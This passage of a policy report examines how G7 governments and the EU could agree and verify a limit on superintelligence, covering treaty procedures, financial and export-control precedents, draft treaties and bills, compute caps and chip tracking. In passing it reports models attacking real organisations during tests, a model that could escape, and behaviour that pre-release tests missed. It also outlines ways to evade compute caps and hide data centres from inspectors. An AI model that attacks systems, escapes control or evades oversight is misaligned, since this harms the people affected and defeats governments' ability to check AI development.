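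The EU has taken all these steps once for AI, to join the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The dates below come from Hoxtell (2025), a study of the negotiations published in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, and from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

| Step | Who acts | Date |
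|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Council | November 2022 |
| Negotiation | Commission | Spring 2023 to March 2024 |
| Signature | Council authorises it | 5 September 2024 |
| Proposal to conclude | Commission | June 2025 |
| Consent | Parliament | 2026 |
| Conclusion and ratification | Council | Ratified on 15 May 2026 |

The Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The process took three and a half years, almost half of it after the EU had signed.

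The EU can start applying a treaty much sooner if the Council allows it to apply provisionally before the Parliament has voted. The EU and the United Kingdom settled their post-Brexit trade agreement on 24 December 2020 and applied it from 1 January 2021, about four months before the Parliament consented. But both sides had a fixed deadline and expected chaos at their borders if they missed it, and governments have set no comparable deadline for AI.

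The division of powers between the EU and its member states also affects the timing. Only the EU may conclude a treaty that would affect common EU rules or change their scope. The AI Act is a set of such rules, so the EU signed the AI convention without its member states. A treaty the EU concludes binds them too, so France, Germany and Italy don't have to ratify it separately.

A treaty that also covered military AI would involve powers that the member states have kept for themselves. The EU and all 27 states would normally have to join, and most states would need a vote in their own parliaments. In 2025, nine years after the EU and Canada signed their trade agreement, several national parliaments had still not ratified it. Only the parts within the EU's own powers, which make up most of the agreement, had applied provisionally since 2017. Negotiators might therefore do better to write one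 agreement on commercial developers, which the EU could join quickly, and another on military programmes for the member states.

Any member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission can also ask the Court of Justice whether a planned treaty is compatible with EU law. If the Court finds that it isn't, the EU can't join until the planned treaty or the EU's own treaties change. The Court took almost two years to answer such a question about a trade agreement with Singapore.

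Even a non-binding text can need the Council's approval. In 2016 the Court annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding understanding with Switzerland, because the Council had not approved it. So the Commission's president can't commit the EU to a new policy on superintelligence at a G7 summit without the Council's approval.

### How the other G7 members bind themselves

In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present approve it. That means 67 votes if all 100 senators vote, so a treaty needs strong support in both parties. In 2012 the UN convention on the rights of disabled people fell five votes short in the Senate, 61 to 38, even though it drew heavily on existing US law.

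U.S. presidents often use executive agreements, which bind the country under international law without the two-thirds Senate vote a treaty requires. A president can make one alone if existing law lets him carry it out. Congress can also approve an agreement by passing an ordinary law, which takes a majority in both chambers, although Senate opponents can usually force supporters to find 60 votes.

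An agreement that rests on the US president alone is easy to make and to leave. Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris Agreement on climate in 2016 without asking the Senate. Donald Trump withdrew in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump withdrew again in January 2026. Other governments would take a serious risk if they held back their own AI developers in return for such a promise.

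An executive agreement also gives the president no new power over companies. Under existing law, he could probably promise to control exports or set conditions for the models that federal agencies buy, but he would probably need a new statute to make a private company stop a training run. A company would certainly sue if he tried to rely on emergency powers instead. Since Congress would have to legislate anyway, the most practical course is a law that approves the agreement and creates the power to enforce it.

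The other three non-EU members have easier procedures, at least for a government with a parliamentary majority:

- In the United Kingdom, the government signs a treaty and lays it before Parliament for 21 sitting days, during which the House of Commons can vote to delay ratification, and can do so repeatedly.
- In Canada, the government decides on ratification after putting the treaty before the House of Commons, but federal or provincial legislatures must pass any laws needed to carry it out.
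- In Japan, the cabinet concludes treaties with the approval of the Diet, the national parliament, and the lower house prevails if the two houses disagree.

### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Framework Convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. All seven G7 countries have signed it, if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy. The negotiations are the best available evidence of what these governments will accept in a binding text on AI.

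The Council of Europe began preparatory work in 2019 and set up a negotiating committee in 2022. Its member states had votes, while the United States, Canada, Japan and other observers did not. Even so, Hoxtell, who interviewed participants, found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. The Commission slowed the talks until it had its mandate, because it didn't want a treaty that conflicted with the AI Act, which was still going through the EU's institutions.

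The main dispute was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The Commission wanted it to cover them unless a government opted out. The United States wanted it to cover only public bodies and companies working for them, unless a government chose to include other companies. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so the Biden administration could promise only what the president could already do. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the US position. In January 2024 the talks reached a stalemate, and the United States and its allies threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*.

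The compromise is in Article 3 of the treaty, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature that September. Governments must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. They must also "address risks and impacts" from other companies, but can do so either by applying the treaty's principles to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each government must declare its choice by the time it ratifies.

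Hoxtell calls the treaty's private-sector provision an opt-in, while The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* describes the alternative measures as an opt-out. The provision is a little stronger than an opt-in because no government may ignore the private sector completely, but a government could plausibly argue that voluntary guidelines are an appropriate measure. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles to companies, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will rely on the AI Act. Joining the treaty therefore adds very little to what a frontier developer already has to do in Europe.

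Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the companies that took part in the committee's meetings, but Hoxtell notes that private-sector attendance fell considerably after a fuller draft came out in July 2023. Companies seem to have realized that the treaty would leave the details to governments. If they lost interest in the same way during talks on superintelligence, that would suggest the text was weak.

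The exclusion of national security came from the European side. Member states had insisted on keeping security and defence out of the AI Act, and the Council gave the Commission no mandate to include them in the convention. The Biden administration wanted to cover national security, partly because governments that violate human rights, such as China's, would then find it harder to join, but it eventually gave way. Under the final text, parties don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although they are supposed to respect international law when doing so. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption". It applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so a company working for an intelligence agency could benefit.

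The convention also excludes research and development until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Civil society groups wanted clear duties from the design stage. Officials replied that rules on research would stifle innovation, and that the risks arise when people use a system. The incidents of 2026, in which models attacked real organisations during tests, are strong evidence against the second argument. A government could now reasonably claim that the convention covers such tests, but the text leaves it free to decide otherwise.

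Article 16 requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government can meet this duty by considering a ban and deciding against it. The article also applies to uses of AI, not to building more capable systems.

The convention has few means of enforcement. Each member reports to a Conference of the Parties, made up of all members, within two years of joining and periodically after that. Members settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they agree on. The convention has no international inspectors or penalties, and a government can leave with a little over three months' notice.

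The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe, so all three member ratifications were still missing. If the fifth ratification had arrived in mid-December, the convention would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

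Hoxtell considered US ratification of the treaty "highly unlikely" under Trump, who had also rescinded the executive order on AI that shaped Biden's negotiating position. European governments had weakened the treaty to get the signature of an administration that left office less than five months later. The weaker text remains, and every party would have to accept any amendment to it. In talks on superintelligence, the EU could protect itself by making such concessions conditional on ratification or giving them an expiry date.

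Still, governments designed the convention as a framework that further instruments can supplement, so a smaller group could add a protocol on frontier models that binds only that group. The ozone treaties developed this way, with a general convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol's limits on particular chemicals in 1987. However, the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence from its work, so a protocol there could restrict commercial developers, but governments would need another forum to restrict a military superintelligence programme.

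### Missile technology: controlling supply

The G7 has a better record with arrangements that aren't treaties. In April 1987 its seven members announced the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of shared export rules meant to stop other countries from acquiring missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. The strictest rules cover rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members apply a strong presumption against exporting these, and they never export the factories that make them.

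The Missile Technology Control Regime, which has grown to 35 member countries, has no inspectors, court or treaty. Each government applies the rules through its own export law, and managers of companies that break it can go to prison. In 1990 the United States separately passed a law that punishes foreign companies for trading in missile technology. It used the law the following year against Chinese companies over sales to Pakistan.

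The controls have partly succeeded. Argentina was developing the Condor II missile with money from Egypt and Iraq and parts from European companies. As suppliers withdrew and the United States pressed it to stop, Argentina gave up the project, and it joined the regime in 1993. North Korea and Iran built long-range missiles anyway, and North Korea sold its own abroad. Controls on supply therefore worked best against countries that needed the members' technology and wanted good relations with them.

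Like missile technology, AI has a supply bottleneck. Advanced chips and the machines that make them come from a small number of companies in countries friendly to the G7. This makes the Missile Technology Control Regime a useful precedent for keeping superintelligence out of other countries' hands. But a trained model is a file that can be copied, and export controls on hardware only limit how widely someone with a copy can run it.

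The larger difference is that the regime's members never had to give up anything they wanted for themselves. The United States, Britain and France kept their nuclear missiles and went on improving them. A limit on superintelligence would have to apply first to the members closest to building it. Members can also loosen the rules when the rules get in the way of business. In 2020, after other members had failed to agree on changing the rules, the Trump administration announced that it would treat many slower drones as belonging to the less strict category.

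### Money laundering: peer review and blacklists

At its Paris summit in July 1989, the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), initially to stop drug traffickers from moving their profits through banks. It started with 16 members. The next year it issued 40 recommendations, including that banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and that countries make money laundering a crime. The recommendations aren't legally binding, but most countries have written them into national law.

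The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) owes much of its success to peer review. Officials from other countries read a government's laws, spend about two weeks in the country interviewing regulators and banks, and grade both the laws and how well they work in practice. FATF publishes the results. The Hiroshima AI Process has no such review.

FATF can put countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" and monitor them more closely. It puts the worst cases on a blacklist and may call on its members to take countermeasures against them. Banks then treat customers from listed countries as riskier, because regulators can fine banks for missing a suspicious payment. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of its GDP on average. FATF listed 23 jurisdictions as uncooperative in 2000 and 2001, including Russia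 and Israel, and by 2006 all of them had done enough to come off the list.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* suggests the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as a model for making the standards that AI executives have offered enforceable, with audits of how companies behave. For a limit on superintelligence, foreign reviewers could check whether a country knows where its large data centres are and has inspectors who can stop a training run. Listing a country that fails the review could warn chipmakers and cloud companies, as FATF's listings now warn banks. Another advantage of the model is that China joined FATF in 2007, even though the G7 had created it.

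However, a blacklist works mainly on countries that depend on foreign banks. No G7 country has ever been on either of FATF's lists, even though reviewers gave the United States the lowest possible grade in 2016 for transparency about who owns companies. The most advanced AI developers are American, so an AI blacklist would put the least pressure on the United States, where pressure would matter most.

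FATF also reviewed countries only about once a decade in its last full round, which is far too slow for an industry that releases new frontier models every few months. In 2022 it reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its standards in law, but many still struggled to make them work. FATF can tolerate a lot of failure because it would be worth having even if it missed half of all money laundering. But an AI agreement's successes would count for very little if it missed a single project that produced an uncontrollable superintelligence.

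### Financial stability: Carney's comparison

In February 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors set up the Financial Stability Forum. It brought together officials who had each been watching one part of the financial system. The forum studied risks and promoted common standards, but it couldn't make anyone act, and it didn't prevent the crash of 2008.

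In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a larger group that includes China and India, replaced the G7's Financial Stability Forum with the Financial Stability Board (FSB). Euromoney's *Carney aims to make FSB more than just a talking shop* describes the FSB as the only multilateral forum that brings together monetary, fiscal and regulatory officials. It now includes authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and consults about 70 others, according to the FSB's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). The move to the G20 brought in governments that the G7 couldn't have bound, which is also a reason for Britain to propose its Manchester Compact on human control of AI at the G20.

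The FSB can't make law either, but its members have agreed to peer reviews, and national regulators carry out its standards. Since 2011 it has published a list of banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, 29 of them at first. Regulators make these banks hold extra capital and plan for their own collapse. Banks obey because their national regulator can fine them or take away their licence.

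Mark Carney chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018. In June 2026, after US government action forced Anthropic to take Mythos and Fable offline, he compared the situation with the 2008 financial crisis. "We have similar things in terms of model risk," he said, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries depended too much on a few models and needed to diversify. In September, his AI minister discussed a "technology stability board" with G7 colleagues. The board takes its name and much of its approach from the FSB.

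AI resembles banking before 2008 in one relevant respect. A few very large companies can cause damage in many countries, and no national regulator sees all the risks. A board could list the developers whose models pose the greatest danger and agree on tests for them, leaving national authorities to enforce the results.

But diversification, Carney's remedy for over-reliance, doesn't reduce the risk from superintelligence. If one bank fails, it helps to have others that work differently. With superintelligence, the danger is that somebody builds a machine nobody can control, and each additional frontier developer is one more that could do it. Diversification would protect Canada from a sudden loss of access, but it could make a limit on development harder to negotiate.

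The FSB also coordinates regulators that already have strong powers. Banks needed licences and accepted inspectors long before 1999, whereas most G7 governments have no authority to stop an AI company from training a model. A technology stability board set up now would resemble the weak forum of 1999 more than the board that replaced it. Governments gave the FSB more authority only after a crisis, and they could still repair the banking system afterwards.

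The FSB itself has begun to worry about AI as a threat to banks. On 31 August its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, warned of risks from frontier models. He wanted countries to strengthen their cybersecurity and do more to correct vulnerabilities, according to *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (Vasques, 2026). That task suits financial regulators because they can require banks to repair their software, although they have no power over what AI companies build.

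### The minimum tax: matching laws and an American exemption

The minimum tax on large companies is the clearest case of a G7 statement that became binding law. On 5 June 2021 the G7 finance ministers agreed in London that big multinational groups should pay at least 15% on their profits in every country where they operate. By October, 136 countries had accepted the plan. In December 2022 the EU adopted it as a directive, which member states must write into national law. Poland and then Hungary had delayed it, because EU tax decisions need unanimity. The rules cover groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million and began to apply at the end of 2023.

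The plan included a way to deal with countries that stayed out. Suppose a group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 9%. It pays €9 million there, and the country where it is headquartered can collect another €6 million to bring the total to 15% (leaving aside a deduction for staff and buildings). If the headquarters country doesn't, other countries where the group operates can. A tax haven therefore gains little by refusing to join, because the group pays the difference anyway and another government gets the revenue. Ireland, which had long attracted companies with a rate of 12.5%, introduced a 15% tax for large groups in 2024.

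This part of the deal needed no treaty, because each country could pass its own law. The other main part would have let countries tax a share of the profits that the largest companies make from customers within their borders, and it did require a treaty. Governments missed their June 2024 deadline for signing that treaty, which is still not in force. US ratification would also have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. For AI, this is a good argument for starting with matching laws, since each legislature can act by its usual majority and the first laws can take effect before the last government has decided.

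But the United States never adopted the minimum tax in its agreed form. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States. Congress then considered a new tax on investors and companies from countries it considered to be taxing American groups unfairly. In June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt US-owned groups from the top-up taxes that foreign governments would have collected on profits earned in other countries, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. The wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026. US groups still pay any minimum tax that a country charges on profits earned within its own borders.

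A similar design for AI would let other governments act whenever a developer's home country didn't. For example, they could bar a company from selling any models if it had trained one without inspection. This would reduce the advantage of moving to a country with no rules. The method suits tax particularly well because a government can collect missing money years later, with interest. It would be much less useful against a superintelligence that a company had already built.

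The exemption is the most worrying part of the precedent. The G7 governments and the EU had a law in force and a way to collect the money, and they gave up much of that money within six months of Trump's return to office. The minimum tax still works to some extent without US groups because many large multinationals are based elsewhere, but an AI agreement with the same exemption would leave out OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

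## What a limit on superintelligence would say and how it would be checked

Whether governments choose a treaty or matching national laws, they need to specify what developers may not do. Campaign groups, researchers and a few legislators have already written several proposals, which range in length from a one-sentence demand to a draft treaty that specifies how many AI chips anyone may keep without inspection.

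### From a statement to a draft treaty

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is a one-sentence demand for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. More than 71,000 people have signed it. The prohibition is in effect a conditional pause, because it would be lifted once scientists broadly agreed on safety and control and the public was strongly in favour. The statement doesn't define superintelligence or specify who would decide when scientists agree. Negotiators would have to settle both points, and would probably lose some signatories with each decision.

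The Global Call for AI Red Lines, from September 2025, urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement, and to build on the voluntary commitments that companies have already made. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December. The call leaves the choice of red lines to them. They could satisfy it by forbidding a particular behaviour, such as a model copying itself to other machines, without limiting how capable a model may be, which would leave superintelligence legal.

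The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, has gone much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The first article follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Each party promises not to develop superintelligence, to stop anyone in its territory from doing so, and to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against attempts elsewhere.

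MIRI's definition of superintelligence is an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the drafters add a presumption. If a developer exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation, the law assumes that it is trying to build superintelligence. A prosecutor would then only have to prove how much computing the developer did. The main limits are:

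- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer must submit its code and data for review and wait for written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Nobody may keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and the drafters use it as a unit because newer chips are faster.

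The proposed ban would start at a tenth of the training compute that triggers the AI Act's extra duties. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the ban's threshold by mid-2025, and the proposal would let their owners keep running them.

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, and each would have a veto. The other G7 governments and the EU would have no vote unless the council admitted them. Scher and colleagues argue that only those two countries are indispensable, and that fewer vetoes allow faster decisions. That may be true, but it would be hard to persuade Japan or the EU to accept Chinese inspectors under rules that neither could vote on.

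### Bills in London, Washington and Ottawa

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wants national bans first. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a British ban as a first step toward an international agreement. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026, but bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government won't support the bill but is considering narrower measures on national security risks.

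ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The bill would also regulate three "precursors", which are computing resources, dangerous skills and automated AI research. The home secretary would designate large suppliers of computing power, who would have to keep records of their customers and report how they divide their capacity, but the bill sets no cap on computing power.

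An individual who intentionally or recklessly develops superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could pay up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The prohibition would also bind the British government, whereas the AI Act exempts military and national security systems.

The US bill came five days earlier. Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written its rules. Violators would risk 20 years in prison, and companies would risk the "corporate death penalty", presumably dissolution.

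Their definition is much broader than ControlAI's. It covers any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that frontier models already on sale meet this test. The sponsors may intend that, but other governments would struggle to accept a ban on superintelligence that also removed products their citizens use every day.

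ControlAI is asking the Canadian government to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. MPs from several parties and some senators support the campaign.

Proposals that set a compute cap differ widely in where they set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares MIRI's draft with three others: a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute.

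| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^24 operations | 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Not specified |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 |

The highest caps on training are a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting it too high could be a fatal mistake.

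### Training compute as the trigger

Proposals to cap training compute go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The great advantage of a cap is that inspectors can calculate in advance how long a given number of chips would take to break it:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. For 10,000 chips to perform 10^25 operations takes:

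10^25 ÷ (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

For 16 chips to perform 10^24 operations takes:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

This is why drafters exempt small clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many, and a laboratory that does would need years to break even the lowest cap. The same formula gives the times for other clusters and caps:

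| Chips | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

Someone determined to cheat could go faster. If chips use 8-bit numbers and spend half their time on useful work, as Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in two years and MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10^22 in about a week.

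The biggest weakness of a fixed compute cap is that developers keep finding more efficient methods. According to Scher and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 10^24 in two years. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

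MIRI's treaty would let a technical body lower the caps. In an emergency, the body could do so immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The treaty would also ban research that makes training more efficient, because otherwise the caps would eventually have to cover ordinary consumer computers.

Developers can also get around a cap without any new discovery. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways: training an existing model a little more, transferring abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, enlarging a model after its first training run, and using more compute when the model answers questions. MIRI's separate limit on further training covers the first and partly covers the others. But using more compute to answer questions isn't training, so a training cap doesn't limit it.

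Scher and colleagues accept that once a model is dangerous to run, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which requires more invasive checks. They focused on training because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to advance AI research much. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so negotiators starting now would probably need to monitor some existing models too, and a training cap alone will achieve less the longer governments wait.

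### Measured capabilities as the trigger

A limit on what models can do would address governments' concerns more directly than a limit on compute. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer one, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A rule that requires developers to stop when a test shows a dangerous ability would take effect only after the dangerous model exists, and by then someone could steal it or it could escape.

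Tests also miss things. A test can show that a model has an ability, but if the ability doesn't appear, that may only mean the testers didn't find the right way to bring it out. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal the behaviour it discovered this summer. A company that will lose billions if its model fails the tests also has a strong incentive not to test thoroughly.

ControlAI's bill covers four skills when a model can use them without real human direction: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. The home secretary would have to set precautions against any "material improvement" in these skills. This wording is a serious problem because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking too. The bill could stop almost all work on better general-purpose models if it is read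 strictly, but would stop very little if it is read loosely.

The draft addresses part of this by leaving the details to regulations. Ministers could specify tests and thresholds, but the results would be evidence of an improvement, not conclusive proof. They would also have to explain to Parliament how each precaution reduces a particular risk, and review that explanation at least every six months.

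The bill also tries to prevent companies from preparing their models for the test. Inspectors could examine a model without the developer watching, and the developer couldn't keep a record of the questions. If a dangerous skill was approaching a level that threatened national security, the home secretary could order a renewable halt of up to six months, even if the company had broken no rule. This power is useful because nobody has to predict the right threshold years in advance, but it depends on a minister being willing to stop a valuable company on uncertain evidence.

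### Forbidden activities as the trigger

A rule against automated AI research would cover recursive self-improvement directly, however little compute the developer used. ControlAI's bill would make it a crime to pursue AI systems that do such research "to a substantial extent" and with "material autonomy". Under the bill, this research includes choosing hypotheses, designing experiments, training models and designing AI chips.

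Developers already use AI for much of their programming, so what the bill covers depends heavily on the word "autonomy". Under the bill, a system acts with material autonomy only if no person specified or approved its goals and methods before each important stage. A company could try to avoid this definition by employing someone to approve every stage after a quick glance. For dangerous skills, ControlAI tells courts to disregard "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, but it didn't repeat those words in the clause on research. Adding them would help, though judges would still have to decide what counts as a substantial extent.

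MIRI's draft would restrict human researchers too. It would ban research on subjects including methods that greatly increase general capabilities or reduce the compute needed for training, ways to train a model across many scattered sites, and better AI chips. Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal, though a method that makes a medical model learn faster may do the same for a general one.

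The draft treaty would address this vagueness with an official list of approved techniques. Any training run above 10^22 operations could use only techniques on the list, and researchers could ask the treaty's technical body whether a project was allowed. A list is easier to follow than a definition, but the officials who kept it would have great power over a field of science.

In the United States, a research ban would probably be challenged on constitutional free speech grounds. American law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the secrecy law was constitutional.

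The most practical text would probably have a compute cap as its main rule, because inspectors can apply it before a model exists. Tests during training could stop a run even below the cap, and a ban on automated research would slow the efficiency gains that weaken the cap. ControlAI's bill includes the tests and the ban on automated research, while MIRI's draft includes the cap and the tests but handles automated research mainly through its wider research ban.

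### Finding the chips

Governments will hesitate to accept any of these limits unless they can check on each other. Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026).

To check a compute cap, inspectors first need to know where the chips are. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could give every chip an identity at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. Taiwan isn't a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues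 suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

Under MIRI's draft, governments would have 120 days to register their existing clusters and move them into monitored facilities. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

A chip could also help prove its location. Trusted computers at known places would send it a coded message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip must be nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such computers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

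Finding chips that a government has chosen to hide is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but found the data centres for only 15% of the total. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, and further work could trace many of the other chips. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might remain unaccounted for.

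Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100 chips. One program that looks for data centres in these images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every site below. A 10-megawatt data centre has unusually large cooling equipment outside for a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and a facility with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

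Electricity records can confirm a suspicion if the power companies cooperate. Data centres use a large and steady amount of power, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, so a country could try to hide a data centre by placing it beside one of those. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips might escape detection if a government actively conceals it, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

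A high cap is therefore much easier to check than a low one, but it allows far more capable models. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would break a cap of 10^24 operations in about a month, and satellites would probably miss it. Even 10,000 chips would need eight years to break a cap of 10^27. If efficiency keeps improving threefold each year, in a little over six years developers will be able to do with 10^24 operations what takes 10^27 today.

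### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell training from ordinary use. With current methods, chips exchange far more data with one another when training a model than when answering customers' questions, so slower cables between them would make training impractical but still allow ordinary use. This works less well as companies learn to train models over slow connections. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

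Software can also recognise training from a data centre's power and network use. In one test it identified training correctly 95% of the time, but the operators were cooperating. Nobody has properly tested how well it works when an operator disguises the training.

A stronger method is to require operators to declare what they run, and have inspectors check the declarations. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a way to do this without giving away secrets. A device on the data centre's external connection would record a fingerprint (a short code that changes if the data changes) of all the data that passes, along with the time. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the recorded fingerprints.

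Governments could eventually build such checks into the chips. An H100 chip already counts its operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. Scher and colleagues think adding new security features to existing chips could take only one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

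If inspectors can't trust any of these methods, they can switch the chips off. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this as a last resort, in which rival states send inspectors to confirm that the hardware has no power. It is the simplest check, but companies would lose the income from running their existing models, so governments would have to give up much more for the agreement.

### What people can report

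*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the US research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three use technology: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are national intelligence agencies, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. The last two could expose a secret project because any of the engineers it needs might talk.

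The layers that depend on people need the least preparation. ControlAI's bill, for example, would give whistleblowers an anonymous way to contact the authorities, legal protection from retaliation, and immunity from prosecution if they acted in good faith and tried to prevent the breach. But nobody knows how well these methods would work against a government that picks loyal staff and threatens their families.

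Monitoring people matters even more for a ban on research, because they can develop dangerous ideas without a large building. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible checks, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but warns that some aren't ready and others may prove undesirable. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research MIRI wants to ban. Governments could interview them, keep track of where they work and help them find other jobs. In 1994 the United States and other countries set up a centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they wouldn't sell their knowledge.

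### What governments could start now

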